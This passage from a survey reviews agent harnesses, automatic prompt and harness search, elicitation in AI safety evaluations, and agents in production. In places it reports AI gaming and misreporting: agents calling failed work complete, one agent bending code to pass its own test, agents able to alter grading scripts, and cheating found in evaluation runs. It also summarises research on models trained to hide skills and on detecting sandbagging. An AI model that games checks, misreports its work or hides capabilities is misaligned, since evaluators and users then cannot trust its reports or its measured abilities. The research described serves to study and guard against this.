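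The task supplied a great deal in advance. The researchers chose how to divide the work, knew the number of steps, and decided what each call needed to see. The strategy in the prompt leaves nothing to plan:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move it one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

This rule needs only the last move and the current position. Shojaee and colleagues had supplied a recursive algorithm, which moves a stack by first moving a smaller stack, and so on down to one disk. A model following it must remember which of many unfinished sub-stacks it is working on. Part of the difference between the two experiments may therefore come from the choice of algorithm. Because the solution was known, Meyerson and colleagues could also measure error rates beforehand and choose the cheapest suitable model.

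MAKER is therefore strong evidence that voting can make execution reliable, but it did not test planning. In a small follow-up, the model also had to divide the problem, splitting multiplications into simpler parts and voting on each split. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 percent of those with six digits. Most real tasks are harder to divide and have no exact answers to compare. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into steps this small.

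### Short contexts for real agents

Software agents, unlike MAKER, normally keep their whole history in the context. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they need to. In the most extreme version, each context lasts for one action. The model receives the task and a summary of the state of the work, runs one command, sees the result and updates the summary. The harness then deletes everything except the summary and starts again.

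| Model and benchmark | Solved with full history (%) | Solved with one action per context (%) | Median longest context, full history | Median longest context, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 70.2 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2 | 51.8 | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 82.4 | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6 | 84.3 | 17,000 | 8,000 |

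The differences are no larger than those that often appear between reruns of the same agent. Milder versions, which wrote a summary only when the context reached a set length, changed scores by −3.7 to +5.6 points across six benchmarks. Short contexts are also cheaper to serve. On the same hardware, generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window, depending on the model.

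Belcak and colleagues also stored long documents as files that the agent could search with command-line tools, while the comparison model received the whole text in its prompt. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40. The agent had both the tools and a shorter context, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, whose coding agents lost four to five points when the harness compressed their context. The length of the tasks may explain the difference. Half of the full-history runs in the table never exceeded 32,000 tokens, whereas rebuilding an entire program involves many more requirements that a summary can lose. A summary of fixed size must also fail on some tasks. For example, if an agent keeps tossing a coin and may later have to report any one of the results, there will eventually be more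 results than the summary can hold. Belcak and colleagues suggest saving the full record outside the context and letting the agent search it, as Li and colleagues did in their simulation of a student's year.

### Where current coding agents level off

Agents can now often finish a single software task that would take a person many hours. They do much worse when they have to keep building on their own code. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, assembled 69 projects, each a series of 5 to 15 large requests. One project begins with an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. The agent starts each request from its own earlier code, has two to four hours to finish, and is graded by hidden tests. It solves a project only if it passes the tests for every request.

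| Model | Steps passed (%) | Whole projects solved (%) | Solved at least once in four runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1 | 17.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1 | 10.1 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7 | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The study included 38 projects that none of its nine models solved. Even so, the whole-project scores are much higher than they would be if the outcome of each step were independent of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8 percent of steps, so under independence it would complete a typical eight-step project only about 1 percent of the time. Successes and failures cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2 percent of the steps that followed a success and 14.1 percent of those that followed a failure.

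Inherited bugs are one likely cause, since most of the tests also recheck earlier features. But some projects are harder than others and some models are weaker, which would produce the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues did not run a control in which each step starts from correct code, so they can't separate these causes. Many individual steps are also too hard for the models even early in a project. Claude Opus 5.5 had an unbroken record in just 54.7 percent of runs in the first fifth of a project, and in 19.2 percent by the last fifth.

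The agents rarely ran out of time, so giving them more would do little. Only 12 percent of the failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52 percent of a sample of final reports from failed steps, the agent described the work as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26 percent, the agent listed failing checks or missing features but had stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

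An agent has to notice a mistake to recover from it, but the agents often checked their work only against tests they had written. If an agent misreads a specification, its tests contain the same misreading. One run with Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of arguments in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, although this contradicted the standard in its own files. Successful runs more often looked for an independent reference. On a project about encrypted connections, a run with Claude Opus 5.5 found an established test suite in its local package store, built it, and fixed the bugs it exposed. A run with Gemini 4 Argon compared its work with only one existing program and failed.

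## Automatic search for better prompts and harnesses

People wrote nearly all the prompts and harnesses in the experiments so far. A program can also search for them by trying many versions with the same frozen model and keeping those that score best. If it finds a version that scores much higher than the human-written ones, that could mean the human design left some of the model's ability unused. But a search can also raise the score by using more tokens per task or by fitting the particular tasks used in the search.

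### How the search works

Most searches repeat five steps:

1. Run the model with the current prompt or harness on some practice tasks.
2. Read the records of the failures.
3. Propose an edit that might prevent them.
4. Test the edited version.
5. Keep it if it does better, and otherwise discard it.

Editing the harness helps only if the harness caused the failure, which can be hard to tell. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, suggest looking at several runs of the same task. If the model names the right fix in its reasoning but the editing tool rejects the patch, the harness is at fault. If the tools work but the model's solution is wrong on every retry, a new harness is unlikely to help.

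The earlier systems searched only over prompts. In DSPy, a framework Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer writes a program of model calls and declares each call's inputs and outputs. An optimiser then tries different instructions and worked examples for each call and keeps the combination that scores best.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) made more use of failures. Its program runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks, then shows a model the outputs, the scores and any comments from the scoring software, such as a compiler's error message. The model then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, the program scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. The next edit can start from any prompt in the pool that is the best on at least one task, even if its average is poor. With the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised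 the average score over four benchmarks by 12.4 points. Always editing the prompt with the best average raised it by only 6.1, because the search got stuck refining one idea.

One of the prompts was for HotpotQA, where a model call has to write a second search query after the first search returns some facts. The original prompt was one line telling the model to produce a query from the question and a summary. The optimised prompt is several hundred words long and tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on HotpotQA rose from 38.0 to 69.0 percent, and its average over six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. But the starting prompts were very simple, so these gains don't show how automatic prompt search compares with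 a careful human prompt writer.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, rewarding prompts that made the model fail. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey and the Nile into the instructions and lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76 to 10 percent. Most of the replies ended with placeholder text instead of an answer, so the prompt had mainly broken the answer format. A search for better prompts can likewise raise a score by repairing the format.

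### An edit that worked on the seventh try

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searches over the code of the whole harness. A coding agent proposes each new version and can look through a folder containing the code, scores and full run records of every earlier version. Access to the run records made a large difference in a text classification test. The median version scored 50.0 percent when the agent could read them, 34.6 percent when it had only code and scores, and 34.9 percent when it had code, scores and summaries.

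One search, on Terminal-Bench 2, started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built harness that scored 64.4 percent in the search's own tests. The first two edited versions fixed what looked like bugs in how the harness handled terminal output and how it decided that a task was finished, but they scored 58.9 and 57.8 percent. The agent running the search noticed that both versions also had a new prompt telling the model to clean up, and concluded that the model was deleting things it still needed. Without that prompt, the first version's fixes scored 63.3 percent. Three more edits also failed to beat the original.

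The seventh version kept the existing prompt and control flow, but added a step before the first model call. It runs one shell command that lists the working directory, the files, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory, then adds the output to the prompt. This saves the two to four steps that a model usually takes to find out what is on the machine, and it made the seventh version the best in the run.

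With Claude Opus 4.6, the final harness scored 76.4 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard. The gap is one or two tasks out of 89, and the search had used those same tasks to develop the harness. Another hand-built harness scored 81.8 percent on the leaderboard, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the public code.

Their text-classification experiment is better evidence that human designs don't use all of a model's ability, because it tested the resulting harness on new examples. The tasks were predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions. The best harness from the search lists all possible labels, gives one relevant example of each, and then shows pairs of similar examples with different labels. It averaged 48.6 percent, compared with 40.9 for the best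 hand-designed method, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. Most of the gain came from the criminal charges task. On nine other datasets not used in the search, it still led by 73.1 to 70.2 percent.

### Models that edit their own harness

The agent that proposed edits in *Meta-Harness* was often stronger than the model that used the harness. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had each model improve its own harness. The starting harness was minimal, with a short prompt and tools for files and shell commands. A program grouped failed runs by cause, and the model proposed several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The table gives success rates in percent on held-out tasks, before and after the search. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web applications.

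| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

These held-out tasks are not a clean test because the program used their scores to decide which edits to keep, even though the model never saw its runs on them. The program accepted an edit only if the score rose on the practice tasks, the held-out tasks or both, and fell on neither. If scores vary enough by chance, some useless edits will satisfy this rule and appear to help.

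The Terminal-Bench percentages come from only 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each. If a harness succeeds on each of 42 attempts with probability one half, its score has a standard deviation of about eight points, so selection could account for a good part of those gains. Selection can't plausibly account for GLM-5's gain of 37 points on the 90 held-out AppWorld tasks.

Most of the edits are standard advice. MiniMax's new harness includes an instruction to create a first version of the required output file early. After 50 tool calls, it adds an instruction to stop repeating failed steps and choose the smallest remaining step. Many hand-built harnesses have similar rules, and OpenHands already detects repeated failures. The experiment therefore shows that a bare harness leaves a lot of ability unused, but not that a good commercial harness does.

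### Gains that don't transfer

Suppose a search uses the broken online shop from the first section as a practice task. It could add "Rounding errors come from the price helper" to the prompt. The agent would pass that test more often, but the line would be useless in any other repository. An edit could even contain the answer itself. Lee and colleagues checked for such edits by reading the code and searching it for strings from particular tasks. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an agent with access to the grading script could also change it, and they recommend keeping the script in read-only storage that the agent can't reach.

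A search that tests dozens of versions on the same few tasks can overfit, because it will favour versions that were lucky on those tasks. To avoid this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran a search method called AHE on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used 10 others to choose the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score of three models was 63.2 percent with both the original harness and the new one.

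They also tested whether using the computation for extra attempts would have helped more. Five rounds of harness search without access to test results gave an average of 67.4 percent on the full benchmark, slightly less than the 68.2 percent from one attempt with the original harness. Five attempts per task, with the model choosing among them, gave 72.3 percent. A developer can run the search once and then reuse the harness, but this advantage is small if the harness doesn't help with new tasks.

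Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tried to make the gains transfer by restricting the search in several ways:

- The number of changes allowed in one edit shrinks over time, which makes it easier to tell which change helped.
- A model reads each edit before the test and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark.
- The program first measures how much the score varies between runs of the unchanged harness, and doesn't treat differences within that range as real gains.
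- An edit that uses more tokens must raise the score enough to justify them.
- The search removes parts that have stopped helping.

They compared this with four other methods, all starting from the same harness with Claude Opus 4.8. Each method adjusted the harness using a set of legal tasks, and the researchers then tested each resulting harness on three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Search method | Legal practice tasks | Average on three other benchmarks |
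|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 |

RRSI gained the least on the practice tasks but the most on benchmarks outside the search. Its 4.7-point gain in this experiment was its largest on any outside benchmark. Its largest gain on practice tasks, 14.1 points, came from a separate search with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 64.6 to 78.7. The harness from that search gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. A gain on the practice tasks is therefore a poor guide to the gain a user would get on other work.

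The harness that RRSI produced for professional work used about 55 percent more tokens per attempt than the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues did not give the starting harness the same extra budget. The extra tokens probably don't explain all of the improvement, since the unrestricted search produced a harness that used even more tokens and gained only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks.

### Learning from some games to play others

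In the largest controlled test of transfer, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), the researchers gave a model an almost empty code repository and had it write a harness for playing ARC-AGI-3 games. The same model then played five practice games with that harness, read the records, and revised the code twice without human help. The researchers ran this process 27 times across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. They tested all 81 harness versions on the five practice games and 20 others, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

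The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 on the others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have made no difference on unfamiliar games. Scores on those games rose in 15 of the 27 cases and fell in 12. Some of these changes were due to chance, since the scores from ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of four points.

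Other changes were too large for that. One revision improved how a harness handled memory and limits on actions, and the score on the unfamiliar games rose from 29.2 to 53.6. In another case, the model replaced a chain of connected calls with separate calls and a limited memory. This cut the cost per game from \$31.39 to \$7.18 but lowered the score from 44.0 to 22.0.

The models changed the harness every time, adding or removing at least 84 lines of code, although the instructions allowed them to leave it unchanged. If a program had kept whichever of the three versions did best on the practice games, the average gain on the other games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new data. The last step of the search loop provides the same safeguard, but their set-up left that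 step to the model's judgement.

Here, human design was well ahead of automatic search. Tycho, a harness that people helped to develop, scores 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5. The harnesses that the same model built for itself averaged 40.0 on 20 of those games. The comparison favours Tycho because its developers used all the public games when choosing its strategy. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, had less to gain from either approach. It scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with harnesses it had built, and 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple harness that preserves its reasoning. Models may also be getting better at this work, since *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that newer releases generally improve harnesses more than older ones do.

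Transfer is unnecessary if the agent adapts its harness during the task. Wang and colleagues tested this on all 25 public games, with a limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could rewrite its stored notes, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups. One of the tools compared successive frames to show what an action had changed. A long game gives the agent frequent feedback and time to use a new tool, whereas most bug fixes are too short for adapting the harness to be worthwhile.

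### Searching compared with training

A developer who can change the weights could instead train the model on the same practice tasks. Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt search with GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, on six benchmarks. Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 45.2 percent to 48.9 percent with reinforcement learning and to 54.9 percent with the optimised prompts. The prompt search used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark, and the training used 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38 percent against 32 percent for the prompt search. Reinforcement learning often uses far more than 24,000 runs, so the result mainly shows that prompt search is efficient when runs are expensive.

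The two approaches can also be combined. *Harness-Zero* first uses search to find a specialised harness for each kind of task. The agent works in a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, while a second model reviews its steps and corrects them before they take effect. This reviewer is guided by the specialised harness's rules, which the agent doesn't see. *Harness-Zero* then fine-tunes the agent's model on the corrected runs, so that it learns to take such steps without the reviewer.

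The table gives the average success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on spreadsheets, simulated applications and a chemistry task.

| Weights | Harness | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Minimal | 23.3 |
| Original | Specialised | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Minimal | 44.3 |

The specialised harness therefore gave nearly all the improvement that fine-tuning did, without changing the weights. But the fine-tuned model no longer needed the extra instructions and tools, and used 27 to 86 percent fewer tokens per task. The corrections also seem to have mattered. In an ablation, training on them led to a 30 percent success rate, compared with 3 to 15 percent for other sources of training data, including runs by a stronger model.

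## Evidence from safety evaluations

A harness that leaves part of a model's ability unused only gives most users worse results, but in a safety evaluation it can make a dangerous model look safe. Developers and outside evaluators test whether a model could, for example, break into computer networks or automate AI research. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only be due to the prompt, tools and budget used in the test. Evaluators call this problem under-elicitation.

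Suppose a model solves one of 20 hacking tasks, and its developer releases it as harmless. Six months later, someone writes a better harness, and the same model solves ten without retraining. If the developer had published the weights, it could not take them back.

Some causes of under-elicitation are mundane, such as refusals and faulty tool use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found both when it reviewed 6,390 records of test runs for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Cheating causes the opposite error, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring looks more capable than it is.

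### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (by Davidson and colleagues) tried to estimate how much ability a model could gain after its initial training. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so the researchers converted them into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$, and a new technique raises this to $p^*$. If a model without the technique would need compute $C'$ to score $p^*$, then

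$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as multiplying the training compute by five. The estimates came from published results, and most are lower bounds.

| Technique | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Language understanding | over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Many benchmarks | over 9 | 10 times |
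| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Mathematics | over 26 | 200 times |
| LATS agent | HumanEval | over 10 | about 80 times |

The measure is unstable. When the researchers fitted a simple scaling curve to results for a mathematics model, the estimated gain from fine-tuning plus majority voting was 6 on GSM8K and 1,200,000 on MATH. They considered some of these values implausible. A very high value may only mean that extra training compute hardly improves that score. The measure also depends on the baseline. LATS looks strong compared with few-shot prompting, but Kapoor and colleagues later found it no more accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4.

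These numbers don't apply to current models. Developers now train models to reason and use tools, so part of the gain is already in the baseline. They also divide training compute between predicting text and reinforcement learning, so "the same model with five times the compute" is ambiguous. For agents, there may be no $C'$ to calculate, because a model without tools can't run code or browse the web however much training it has had. Davidson and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested comparing one agent design with another.

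### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability in human working time instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt each task, and their successful times determine its length. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

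$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls with length. If $\beta = 1$, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. The chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

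METR chooses and adjusts the harness on a small set of development tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Using separate sets prevents METR from fitting the harness to the test tasks, a problem in several of the automatic searches. METR also checks whether the agent cheated and whether it had enough tokens.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Models did less well on work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows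 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be anything from 4 to 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

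Equal ratios may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily after that. So extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

Long tasks are also scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable, so the November results needed new tasks.

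### METR's harnesses against commercial ones

Until at least February 2026, METR made most of these measurements with two harnesses of its own, the ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice before every action, others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Companies have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex, so METR's harnesses might understate what models can do.

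METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. To allow for chance, the analysis used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the existing results and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

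METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per run in case it needed more, but the preliminary result barely changed. The researcher also read the runs in which the commercial harnesses did much worse, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those before comparing the harnesses.

The test may still underrate the commercial harnesses, because companies build them for people who check on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that extra prompting to keep the models from giving up early could have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5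 made for Codex, might also have done better in that harness, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

### Larger token budgets

AISI found a much larger effect when it changed the token budget. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, using a harness that compacted the context when it filled up. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and about 8 percent of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. Older models gained less from large budgets because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

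A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability*, calculated how this affects time horizons. It used 80 percent horizons, which are shorter than METR's usual 50 percent ones.

| Model | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The most capable models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget, so progress that seemed to take eight months took five.

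A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents generally need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. One simulated network would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low score on such a task may only mean that the test ended too soon.

The figure of 14 hours is uncertain, since AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more. AISI used the 2.5-million limit partly because, without it, the newest models solved so many of the tasks that nobody could calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what each can do.

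METR found that quadrupling the token budget made no difference, which seems to conflict with AISI's results. But METR started from 8 million tokens, more than three times AISI's lower limit, and most of its tasks did not involve hacking. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

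Large token budgets are also affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about \$10 and the most expensive cost less than \$60, so an evaluator can't dismiss successes at that limit as too expensive for a real attacker.

### Models trained to hide a skill

Evaluators rarely know the best a model could do, so they can't tell how much a test has missed. Researchers have addressed this by training models to hide a skill. Because they know how well each model can perform, they can measure how much of that performance each method recovers.

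In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full skill without the password. So few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch, which suggests that the ability was still in the weights. Fine-tuning on one hidden skill often restored others too. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked, but less reliably. This lower reliability is a serious limitation if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would have to write the demonstrations.

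*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the weights. Prompting recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the models that the researchers had made hardest to unlock. They recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

A frozen model that fails despite good prompts and a good harness may still have the skill in its weights. But researchers built these models to resist elicitation, so the results don't show how often ordinary models have skills that prompts can't elicit. They also don't show that fine-tuning would work on a model that hid its abilities without being built to.

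Evaluators also look for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR concluded that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, but the review uncovered many cases of cheating. METR had asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the measured capabilities could be misleading. It also had to rely partly on what OpenAI said about elicitation when it assessed the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

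### What safety frameworks ask for

Several developers have written elicitation into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for testing models without the safety training that could mask an ability, and for considering the fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Even an existing model was due a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, evaluations aimed to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model, using its highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses.

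The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk of both under-elicitation and deception by the model. They can adjust the test-time compute, tools and scaffolding, write better prompts, or fine-tune the model. They should put in at least as much effort as realistic misusers would, and the test set-up should match the way people will use the model.

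A test that meets the "state of the art" when it is run doesn't account for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues had proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. If an eight-hour horizon would be dangerous, for instance, the measures might begin at four hours, which allows for one doubling. AISI's larger budget raised the horizon about sevenfold, so a buffer of this size would be too small to make up for a low test budget. It would protect only against improvements beyond what a test with a generous budget had already measured.

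### How close tests come to the ceiling

METR's comparison is the best evidence that careful evaluators already bring out most of what a model can do. Harnesses that two companies had tuned for their own models didn't beat METR's general ones. Liu and Han found similarly small differences between harnesses on bug fixes. METR had also worked hard on its agents in earlier years, and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better-trained models. If further training is the main source of improvement, someone who only has access to the frozen model is unlikely to find much unused capability.

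But similar scores across harnesses don't establish a ceiling, since all the harnesses may lack the same useful feature. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that preserved its reasoning and compacted long conversations. An evaluator who had tried only harnesses without those features might have found similar scores and badly underestimated the model. AISI's results are further evidence against the ceiling view, because they came from simply letting the agent continue.

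The choice among good harnesses probably makes little difference to evaluation results on software tasks of a few hours. Token limits are a bigger problem on long tasks where an agent can check its own work, such as hacking. Failures on tasks that need judgement are the hardest to interpret. When METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models had designed, the models may have lacked the ability or needed feedback that no test suite could give.

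## Surveys and records of agents in use

Companies that put agents to work often accept less ability in return for more control, whereas safety evaluators try to get as much as possible out of a model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed and surveyed people who build these agents about how they do it. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or on trial with real users.

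### Short runs and human checks

| Practice | Share (%) | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model without fine-tuning it | 70 | 20 interviewed teams |
| Using a workflow | 80 | 20 interviewed teams |
| Writing prompts by hand, with or without a model's help | 79 | 53 surveyed systems |
| Using an automatic prompt optimiser | 9 | 53 surveyed systems |
| Taking at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68 | 60 surveyed systems |
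| Having people check the results | 74 | 31 surveyed systems |
| Having a model judge the results | 52 | 31 surveyed systems |

Some of these groups are small. The 70 percent figure comes from 14 of 20 teams, so even if the teams had been chosen at random, the true share could be from about 48 to 85 percent.

The teams preferred prompting partly because a fine-tuned model needs costly retraining whenever the provider releases a new version. New versions can also break prompts and harnesses, and one team kept an old model running because newer ones disrupted its agent.

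A typical workflow helps clinicians get insurers to approve a treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The steps and their order are fixed, but the agent decides how to do each one.

Frequent human checks limit the damage from compounding errors, because a person who checks every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. The right interval depends on the model, and these teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed rates because the field changes quickly.

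People do much of the checking because most of these jobs have nothing like a test suite. When an AI agent handles insurance work, people may discover its mistakes only through a financial loss or a delayed approval. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of competing versions. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the results. Some teams sent experts the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest.

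Two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for repeated attempts. But choosing among them requires a good verifier, which many of these teams lacked.

### Waste from the harness and from the model

Two 2026 studies examined records of agents' runs to find out how many of the tokens were necessary. Both used benchmark tasks rather than customers' work, so they could change the harness or the model while keeping the tasks the same.

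Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, examined 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They counted how often an agent reread code it had already retrieved, wrote a script nearly identical to an earlier one, or reran the same tests without changing its patch. In one run, Claude Code wrote four similar test scripts and ran one test eight times in the same way, repeatedly getting the same error. The table gives the average percentage of a task's cost that went to these behaviors.

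| Harness and model | Rereading code | Similar scripts | Repeated tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.01 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 6.86 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 9.57 | 3.17 | 21.16 |
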